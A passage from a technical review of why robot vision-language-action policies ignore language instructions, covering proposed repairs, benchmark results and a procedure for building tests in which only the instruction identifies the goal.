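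2. In the second branch, the order is images, instruction, queries. The queries can draw on both, and the network learns to predict the demonstrator's movements in the ordinary way.
3. A reward R is higher when the first branch's queries make the instruction more probable than the images alone do.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{second}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} - 0.1\,R$$

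When the robot is in use, it runs only the second branch.

The reward does not quite match the idea behind it. In the first branch, the queries depend only on the images, so any information they contain about the instruction is already in the images. The reward may make that information easier for the network to use, but it does not directly reward movements that depend on the instruction.

On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding only the queries gave 57.5%, and adding the first branch without the reward gave 61.3%. The reward thus seems to account for nearly half the gain, but tripling its weight lowered the score to 61.6%. The 55.2% starting score is uncertain because the ordinary policy's results on the four tasks are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests only 24 attempts per task. If so, chance could account for several points of the gain.

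SimplerEnv is also a doubtful test of instruction following, since a policy could in principle recognise its four tasks by sight. RoboCasa's kitchen tasks raise a similar doubt. LangForce averaged 52.6% there, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary policy, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary policy on the two tasks where the policy trained without instructions trailed it by the most. One of LangForce's largest gains, from 46% to 72%, came on putting a bottle in a cabinet, where the policy without instructions had already reached 70%. Each score comes from 50 trials, but the results do not suggest that LangForce's gains were largest on the tasks that depended most on the instruction.

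Lian and colleagues' experiment with a real arm is more convincing. They collected 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot needed the instruction to choose between them. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. Better grasping could explain some of the extra successes, because Lian and colleagues don't report how often each policy reached for the wrong vegetable.

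### Protecting the language ability

LangForce also provides some evidence that ordinary robot training erodes language ability. After such training, the vision-language model produced gibberish when Lian and colleagues gave it a mathematics problem in plain text, while the model trained with LangForce could still solve it.

To test whether keeping the model fluent was enough, the researchers trained another version that also had to predict the instruction from the images. It scored 56.9% on SimplerEnv, less than two points above the ordinary policy. It could still write fluent sentences, but when asked about large language models, it answered with an instruction to pick up some broccoli. This suggests that erosion is not the main problem, but it isn't a clean test, because practice at guessing the instruction from the scene may strengthen the shortcut the researchers wanted to remove.

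Xu and colleagues' method, BayesVLA, splits training into two stages. It first trains a policy on images alone to propose plausible movements, such as ways to grasp each object in the scene. A smaller component then learns to choose among the proposals using the instruction. Because this component doesn't have to learn how to move, it needs less training and should overwrite less of what the pretrained model knows about language. Xu and colleagues report that BayesVLA generalises better to new instructions than existing methods. But separating the stages also stops the visual shortcut from competing with language during training, so the improvement could come from removing that competition or from preserving the model's language knowledge.

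Xie and Alanwar cite more specific evidence, a 2026 paper in which Zhang and Bisk preserve instruction following by changing only how fine-tuning searches for a solution, without adding data or altering the architecture. If fine-tuning on the same predictable demonstrations can either keep or lose the ability, the demonstrations alone don't determine the outcome.

### Exaggerating what the words change

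Fang and colleagues leave the policy as it is and correct its output. Their method, *counterfactual action guidance*, predicts each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,\big(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Setting ω to 1 gives the original policy, and larger values give the words more influence. The method applies the same idea as the game-playing agent SIMA, but to the final movements of a robot arm.

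Suppose the usual object is on the left and the instruction names one on the right. Without the instruction, the policy would move the gripper 4 centimetres to the left. With it, the policy would move the gripper 1 centimetre to the left, still towards the wrong object. The instruction has therefore shifted the movement 3 centimetres to the right. With ω at 1.5, the corrected movement is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, which is half a centimetre to the right.

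The prediction without the instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction blanked or from a second policy trained on images alone. With a second policy, π0.5's grounding rate on LIBERO-CF rose by 15.5 points, from 30.8% to 46.3%, and its success rate rose by 8.5 points. Blanking the instruction needs no extra training but gave smaller gains of 9.7 points in grounding and 3.6 points in success. The table shows the effect of guidance with a second policy.

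| Policy | Instructed task, original | Instructed task, guided | Scene's own task, original | Scene's own task, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 21.7% | 60.9% | 36.2% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 10.4% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 2.1% | 78.6% | 41.0% |

Guidance was much better at stopping the scene's usual task than at producing the instructed one. For OpenVLA-OFT, it cut completion of the usual task by 38 points but raised completion of the instructed task by less than two. On the suite whose instructions name a different object to pick up, the model never completed the instructed task, with or without guidance.

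A likely reason is that the method can only amplify an existing response to the words. If the instruction makes no difference to the predicted movement, the term in brackets is zero. With a second policy, that term also includes differences between the two networks that are unrelated to language, and guidance amplifies those too. This would explain why OpenVLA-OFT so often failed at both tasks on that suite. When Fang and colleagues obtained the second prediction from the same policy with a blank instruction, the policy still did the usual task in 94% of episodes.

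A common way to prepare a model for guidance is to delete some of the instructions in training, so that one policy can predict reliably both with and without an instruction. This made π0.5 more likely to do the scene's own task, and guidance did not make up for it. Success on the new Spatial tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the robot did the scene's own task in 86.5% of episodes. Training without instructions in predictable scenes probably taught the policy to choose its task by sight.

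### Adding demonstrations of other tasks

If predictable scenes are part of the cause, demonstrating more than one task in each scene should help. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on some of LangGap's new tasks, using demonstrations that a program generated:

| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new | 0% | 28% |
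| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Hou and Zhao call the fall from 28% to 4% a dilution effect. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps regardless of the number of tasks, and each score comes from only 50 episodes. Success rates in the five-task run ranged from 60% when the changed instruction referred to the other of two identical bowls to 10–20% when it named a different kind of object.

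Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs are fundamentally limited in how they understand language. The Goal suite is strong evidence against this, because π0.5 learned ten tasks in one scene and completes 98% of episodes. Hou and Zhao's policy scores 6.2% on tasks it has just practised, with about 150 demonstrations of each, so the problem is probably in its training. They trained only a small set of added weights, on a single graphics card, and used programmed movements that may differ from the human demonstrations the policy had learned from before.

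Fang and colleagues got better results on a real arm with far fewer demonstrations. In each scene, they trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. The table gives its total successes on four alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations per alternative task | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
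| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Some of this improvement could come from learning new movements, such as how to put a cup in a basket. But two of the four tasks were to pick up the left or right cup in the row of three, which takes almost no new skill. Success on those two tasks rose from 0 of 20 with no demonstrations to 6 of 20 with two demonstrations, and to 13 of 20 when the researchers also used guidance. Without demonstrations, guidance did not help on either task, as one would expect if the policy's movements did not yet depend on "left" and "right".

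Another option is to create the alternative demonstrations artificially, as *CAST* (Glossop and colleagues, 2025) does for robot navigation. *Encoded but Not in Control* and Zhang and colleagues describe the method as adding synthetic examples to existing data that pair a different instruction with a different action. According to *CAST*'s subtitle, these labels improve instruction following. Such examples are probably easier to produce for navigation, where a program can work out a short path to another doorway, than for a robot arm, which needs a working grasp.

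### Which causes fit the repairs

The demonstrations on the real arm are the best evidence that predictable scenes contribute to the problem, since two examples of each alternative made a large difference. The coloured square result shows that predictability alone is not enough to cause it. Both results make sense if a predictable scene only makes it possible for a policy to ignore the instruction, and the policy's earlier training determines whether it does. That would also explain why π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT responded so differently to the same swaps in the Object suite, although their pretraining and fine-tuning differ in too many ways to be sure.

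Weakened language ability is probably also part of the cause. Fine-tuning reorganised π0.5's representation of the instruction around the scene, and it left Lian and colleagues' ordinary model unable to answer simple questions. But this loss alone cannot explain why the same network follows instructions on Goal and not on Object.

The token imbalance is the explanation with the least support. LangForce's queries reduce the movement generator's input to 64 tokens, so hundreds of image tokens no longer outnumber the words at that point, and the queries alone raised success by only 2.3 points. But they don't remove the imbalance earlier in the network, where the queries still draw on far more image tokens than words.

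None of the repairs comes close to solving the problem. With guidance, π0.5 still does the scene's usual task more often than the instructed one, and it touches the right object in fewer than half of its episodes. Hou and Zhao tested two of their retrained policies on all 59 new LangGap tasks, including those used in the retraining. The policies scored 22.8% and 20.4%, about the same as π0.5's 21.4% before the extra training.

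## How to build tests in which only the instruction identifies the goal

Several of the fixes for robot policies are hard to judge because researchers tested them in scenes that revealed the task without the instruction. A test of instruction following needs at least two feasible goals in each scene, exactly one of which matches the instruction. Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, InstructMove, to meet this requirement.

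### Objects that compete with the target

InstructMove's simulated tabletop tasks fall into four families, which differ in the words that identify the target:

- In Pick Category, the robot has to lift one of six objects of different kinds.
- In Pick Attribute, it chooses among three objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material.
- In Pick Spatial, it chooses between two objects of the same kind by their position relative to a third, such as the mug to the left of the plate.
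- In Compositional Pick-Place, both the object and its destination have several candidates.

In the three picking families, Zhao and colleagues give a robot half a point if its gripper comes within a set distance of the right object and another half if it lifts that object. The table shows how often four policies reached the right object, and how often a robot would reach it by choosing a candidate at random and going to it. Motus is a world-action model.

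| Task family | Random choice | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Category | 17% | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Pick Attribute | 33% | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
| Pick Spatial | 50% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |

On Pick Category, GR00T reached the right object almost twice as often as Motus, and its main problem was grasping. An ordinary success rate would make the two look about equally bad, because GR00T lifted the right object in 17% of episodes and Motus in 10%.

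On Pick Spatial, none of the four policies did clearly better than a random choice between the two candidate objects. Zhao and colleagues call spatial relations a central bottleneck, but policies that don't use the relation at all could also produce these scores. However, a policy that sometimes reached neither object may handle the relation better than its score suggests.

They also gave π0.5 different instructions in the same 100 scenes. It reached the right object in 74% of episodes with the original instruction, and in 72% when the instruction named another object in the scene. If a policy ignored the instruction and always went to the same object in a given scene, these two rates could add up to at most 100%. π0.5's rates add up to 146%, so it was clearly using the instruction.

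With an empty instruction, the robot still reached some object every time and lifted one in 64% of episodes. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the figures were 99% and 66%. The instruction influenced which object π0.5 picked up, but hardly affected whether it picked one up. One likely reason is that every demonstration in its training data ends with a successful pick.

π0.5 followed these swaps much better than in LIBERO's Object scenes, where it completed between 6% and 38% of swapped instructions. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, since InstructMove only required the robot to lift the object. But the result fits the idea that a policy keeps using language if its training scenes require it.

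The choice of competing objects also matters. π0.5 failed to reach the right object in 18 Pick Category episodes, and in 15 of those it lifted an object that shared an obvious feature with the target. When asked for a yellow lemon, for example, it went for a yellow lotion bottle. Without the bottle, a policy that understood only "yellow" would have passed.

*ReaSCAN* (2021) criticises an earlier grid-world benchmark, gSCAN, for having too few objects that compete with the target. In one gSCAN example, the only competing object was a second red circle, and moving every object except the target would leave the correct sequence of actions unchanged. Irrelevant objects make it harder to guess the target without the instruction, but they don't test whether an agent understood the whole instruction.

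### Several goals from one starting scene

A scene can also permit many goals without containing many objects. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm on three tasks: pressing one of four buttons, inserting a book into one of three positions on a shelf, and placing a drink in one of nine cells of a grid. Within each task, the starting scene was the same for every goal.

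Lin and colleagues studied pretraining. They first taught some policies to connect short phrases with movements, without showing them the camera images, then fine-tuned all the policies on the same 300 demonstrations. Each policy had 20 trials per task. The blind ceilings in the table are the best possible scores without the instruction, given how often each goal was tested.

| Task | Blind ceiling | No pretraining | Ordinary pretraining | Images hidden | Both kinds |
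|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 25% | 60% | 50% | 85% | 75% |
| Place a book | 35% | 15% | 40% | 65% | 85% |
| Place a drink | 25% | 40% | 55% | 95% | 90% |

They tested only four of the nine grid cells, five times each, so a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed on the drink task at most 25% of the time, by always choosing the same tested cell. Guessing evenly among all nine cells would succeed about 11% of the time. On the book task, the three shelf positions had seven, six and seven trials, so always choosing the first would succeed in seven of 20, or 35%. The 40% success rate with ordinary pretraining is therefore hardly evidence of instruction following, but the 85% with both kinds of pretraining is strong evidence.

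The button scores need more caution because a trial counted as a success if the robot pressed the right button at least once before time ran out. A robot that pressed all four buttons in turn could have passed every time. Counting the trial as a failure as soon as the robot pressed a wrong button would prevent this.

*JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from LIBERO's) varied what the robot should do with an object. Its 11 real-robot tasks include handing over an egg and putting the egg on a plate. The team deliberately recorded 150 demonstrations of each placing task but only 80 of each handover, to see whether a policy would still hand something over when asked. π0 succeeded in 32% of the placing trials and 18% of the handovers, and often confused the two. Handovers may also be harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the uneven number of demonstrations caused it.

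Two of their precautions are worth copying. The person who judged each trial did not know which policy was running, and every policy started from the same ten layouts for each task.

### Games that change the rules each time

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced a game called Read to Fight Monsters. The player receives a goal, such as defeating the Order of the Forest, and a document that explains which monsters belong to which team and which weapons beat which monsters. Each game contains two monsters and two weapons. The player must pick up the right weapon and then attack the right monster, and loses by attacking the wrong monster or using the wrong weapon.

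The program reassigns the teams and weapons in every episode, and no complete assignment appears in both training and testing. A player who ignored the text would have to guess between two weapons and between two monsters, and would win at most 25% of games. The weakest model won 25% of games with new rules. Several others won 49%, and Zhong and colleagues saw that these models often took a random weapon and then attacked the right monster, apparently using half of the information they needed. The best model won 83% on average, though its results varied widely between training runs.

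*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) uses a game called Messenger, in which the player collects a message from one character and delivers it to another while avoiding an enemy. A manual describes each character's role. Characters can change roles between games, so two games can look identical but require different moves. The researchers also kept some pairings of character and role out of training. For example, a mage that receives the message in a test game never received it in training.

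The model that won 83% of games in RTFM won 98% of Messenger's simplest training games but only 2.5% of the corresponding test games, where random moves won 7.8%. It had presumably learned to recognise each training manual without learning how a manual assigns roles, much as some robot policies treat instructions as labels. RTFM has more than two million possible sets of rules and Messenger has only 44 training games, which may explain why the model did so much worse on Messenger's test games than in RTFM. Messenger also requires a model to learn which symbol on the screen each word refers to, while RTFM uses the same names in the manual and on the screen. A model that Hanjie and colleagues designed for Messenger won 85% of the simplest test games.

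In Messenger, the player's goal is always to deliver the message, so the text describes the world instead of a principal's wishes. But the method also works for instructions. The test designer keeps the agent's view of the environment the same and changes the instruction so that a different action is correct.

### A procedure for building the test

Designers of robot benchmarks, games and web tasks can all use the same steps:

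1. Cross every goal with every scene. Check that each goal is possible in each scene, as Hou and Zhao did for LangGap, then run all the combinations from the same saved starting state.
2. Balance the goals within each scene. The principal should ask for each equally often, and no goal should be much easier or more noticeable than the others. Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 grasps of each object and reviewed or excluded those that the gripper often failed to lift. Designers should also vary the positions, so that the target isn't usually the nearest or largest object.
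3. Keep some instructions out of training. New combinations of familiar words are especially useful, because an agent that treats whole sentences as labels will fail on them.
4. Record which goal the agent pursued as well as whether it succeeded, and end the episode when it completes any goal. Xie and Alanwar lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO's Goal suite from 97% to 11% by degrading the camera images, without changing the instruction. A success rate alone could make such a failure look like a language problem.
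5. Include some instructions with no valid target, and report them separately. An agent that does nothing would pass all of them, so adding them to the main score would raise the blind ceiling.
6. Publish a blind baseline and a swap test. The baseline checks the benchmark, and the swap test checks a particular policy. InstructMove has a swap test, but Zhao and colleagues report no policy trained without instructions.

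Goals of unequal difficulty make low scores harder to interpret, though they don't raise the maximum score a robot can get without the instruction. If a robot completes only the easiest of five goals, it may have ignored the instruction or lacked the skill for the other four.

### Where the goal can leak

Even a careful design can reveal the goal by accident. The most obvious clue is a set of distractors that always appears with the same target, as in LIBERO's Object suite, but clues can be much smaller. In Liu and colleagues' ordinary scenes, the table had two toy cars when the robot had to hand over a pear, egg or carrot, and one when it had to put the same food on the plate. A policy could tell the two kinds of task apart by counting the cars.

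Judging by their descriptions, the 11 tasks use four distinguishable sets of objects, so a robot that attempts one task per trial could succeed in up to 4/11 of trials (36%) without the instruction. If both kinds of scene had the same number of cars, it could succeed in at most 3/11 (27%).

The cluttered version of the test removes this clue, because the handover and placing scenes contain the same objects. Fast-WAM, one of the world-action models that Liu and colleagues tested, lost 28 points in the cluttered version on the six tasks that originally had the clue. It lost 23 points on the other three handover and placing tasks, so the number of cars probably made little difference to its scores.

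Starting positions and camera angles can also reveal the goal. In an experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, π0 learned one instruction from one camera viewpoint and a second instruction from another. When it received the second instruction from the first viewpoint, it carried out the first task. Using the same saved state and camera for every goal keeps them from revealing the goal during testing, but the training data must also avoid linking goals to particular starting positions or camera angles.

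Feedback during the episode can also reveal the goal. If a light comes on only when the robot presses the right button, the robot can try buttons until it sees the light. The scene should respond to a given action the same way, whatever the principal asked for.

The agent's own earlier moves can also reveal the goal. Lin and colleagues trained a policy on short movements, such as lowering an object, and then replaced the camera images without changing the instruction. With the original images, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. With images from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so in 35%, below the 50% expected by chance. A test that starts from the middle of a recording may therefore measure whether an agent continues the movement already under way.

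Some agents also remember earlier episodes. Lin and colleagues tested their four buttons in a fixed order, which an agent with a memory could learn. Their robot policies probably had no such memory, but a software agent that keeps notes might learn the order. Designers can prevent this by shuffling the order and clearing the notes between episodes.

One way to look for leaks is to train a classifier to predict the goal from the first observation, as Chen and colleagues did on LIBERO. With five equally likely goals and without a leak, the classifier should be right about 20% of the time. A higher score on new episodes would indicate a leak, but a score near 20% wouldn't rule one out, because the classifier may have missed it.

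### Five goals in 20 scenes

If a designer has five goals and 20 scenes, checks that every goal is possible in every scene, and runs each pair once, the test has 100 episodes. An agent that can't see the instruction can succeed in at most 20% of them.

The table shows what three imaginary policies might do.

| Policy | Reached the right goal's object | Completed the right goal | Completed another goal |
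|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, ignores the instruction | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Clumsy, nearly always follows it | 95 | 40 | 2 |
| Skilled, follows it a quarter of the time | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The last two policies have the same success rate but different faults. The third follows the instruction in 25 episodes and guesses in the other 75, getting 15 of those right. Correcting its score for the ceiling gives (40 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 25%, which matches how often it follows the instruction. The same correction badly underestimates how often the clumsy policy follows the instruction, because that policy's success depends mainly on its grip.

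If a blind policy always behaves the same way from the same starting state, it can complete at most one of the five goals in each scene. It cannot exceed 20 successes even by luck. A blind policy that chooses at random can, and its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

or four percentage points. It would score 28% or more in about 3% of such tests, and 31% or more in fewer than 1%. A score of 40% is therefore very good evidence that a policy used the instruction.

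Comparing good policies takes more episodes. For a policy that succeeds 70% of the time, the standard error is 4.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79%. Even that is too narrow if some scenes are harder than others, because the five episodes in a scene then tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

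$$\sqrt{1 + 4\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.2, the interval widens to about 58% to 82%. Adding 20 new scenes would narrow it more than rerunning the first 20. Each goal has only 20 episodes, so the success rate for each goal is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

### The same design in a web shop

A web version could use one customer account and one starting page. Suppose the account has a coffee grinder in its cart, and the page shows a large checkout button and a discount that ends today. The principal makes one of five requests:

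- buy the grinder
- buy two grinders
- save the grinder for later without buying it
- change the delivery address to the office, and do nothing else
- remove the grinder from the cart and buy nothing

All five requests are plausible, but the last goes against what the page encourages. Each requires a different final state of the account, and a program can check that state exactly, including that nothing else changed. An agent that can't see the request can therefore score at most 20% on average, which is the blind ceiling. An agent that does nothing scores zero because every request requires a change, and one that tries several requests in turn will normally leave the account in the wrong state.

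Repeating the five requests with 20 different products would give 100 episodes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 episodes for each of the first four requests but only five of 20 for the last. Its average is 81%, even though it usually fails to cancel a purchase when asked. The benchmark should therefore report the results for each request separately.

*Caution for the Environment* (2024) tested ten multimodal models as agents that operate a screen and found that irrelevant content such as coupons could distract them from the user's goal. Those models are too old to show how often current agents make this mistake. To check whether the discount causes a failure, the designer could repeat the removal request on a page without the discount. If the agent still fails, it may be unable to find the button.

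The designer would need to reset the account after each episode, including the browsing history, recommendations and saved items. Otherwise the page might reveal the previous request. Adding exact dates or product names to the requests would lower the ceiling but wouldn't strengthen the test of the page's influence.

### Are such tests fair?

These scenes are arguably artificial, since people rarely choose among six equally likely objects and usually ask for the usual thing. Suppose a robot completes the usual task 95% of the time and each of four unusual ones 20% of the time. If its owner wants the usual task nine times out of ten, the robot will succeed 87.5% of the time at home but only 35% of the time on a balanced test. The first figure predicts how often the owner will be satisfied, while the second shows that the robot is unreliable when they want something else. Publishing a success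 rate for each goal lets buyers calculate an average weighted by how often they expect to request each one.

Some evidence also suggests that training in artificial scenes helps real robots. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on different sets of demonstrations and asked it to pick up objects from a real table. It reached the right one in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations, and in 34 of 50 when they added 2,000 simulated ones. But the real tables also had at least five similar distractors, so this doesn't show how much the training helps in a typical home. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that scores in their simulator predict scores on real robots.

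Real surroundings often reveal the goal, and a sensible agent uses them, so it makes sense to test this ability as well as instruction following. If mugs usually go in the sink, a robot that ignores language will pass "put the mug away" but fail "put the mug on the shelf". The two scores should stay separate, because success at filling in missing details does not make up for overriding an explicit instruction.

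Extra objects can also make the motor task harder by blocking the gripper or confusing the robot's vision. When Liu and colleagues added distractors, π0's success fell from 30% to 7%, but that drop alone doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the request or struggled with the clutter. Test designers can avoid much of this problem by comparing different instructions in the same cluttered scene, or by adding goals without adding objects, as in the drink task.

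As a further control, researchers can tell the agent directly what it would otherwise have to work out from the words. In Messenger, Hanjie and colleagues gave one version of their model the correct match between each character and its description. That version won 80% of the hardest test games, compared with 10% for the version that had to find the match itself. The games were therefore playable, and most of the difficulty lay in connecting the text to the characters. A robot benchmark could do the same by marking the target object in the camera image.

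### When the agent should ask

Several possible goals in a scene do not make a request unclear. If a table holds a red mug and a blue mug, "pick up the red mug" has one correct answer, and an agent that asks which mug is wasting the user's time. "Pick up the mug" is different, because both mugs match. The right response depends on how many goals match the instruction:

| Goals that match | Example with a red and a blue mug | Appropriate response |
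|---|---|---|
| One | "Pick up the red mug" | Do it |
| Several, and the choice may matter | "Pick up the mug" | Ask which one |
| Several, and any will do | "Pick up either mug" | Choose one |
| None | "Pick up the green mug" | Say that it isn't there |

In InstructMove's main tests, every instruction matches exactly one object. An extra test uses the instruction "object", which matches everything on the table, so picking something up is not clearly a mistake. It would be a mistake if the instruction named an object that was missing.

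An agent that always asks for clarification would handle every unclear request correctly, just as an agent that does nothing passes every request it should refuse. A test therefore has to measure how often the agent asks both when several goals match the request and when only one does. Many robot policies output only movements and cannot ask questions. The designer could accept stopping as the correct response from these policies, provided the training data include examples of when to stop.
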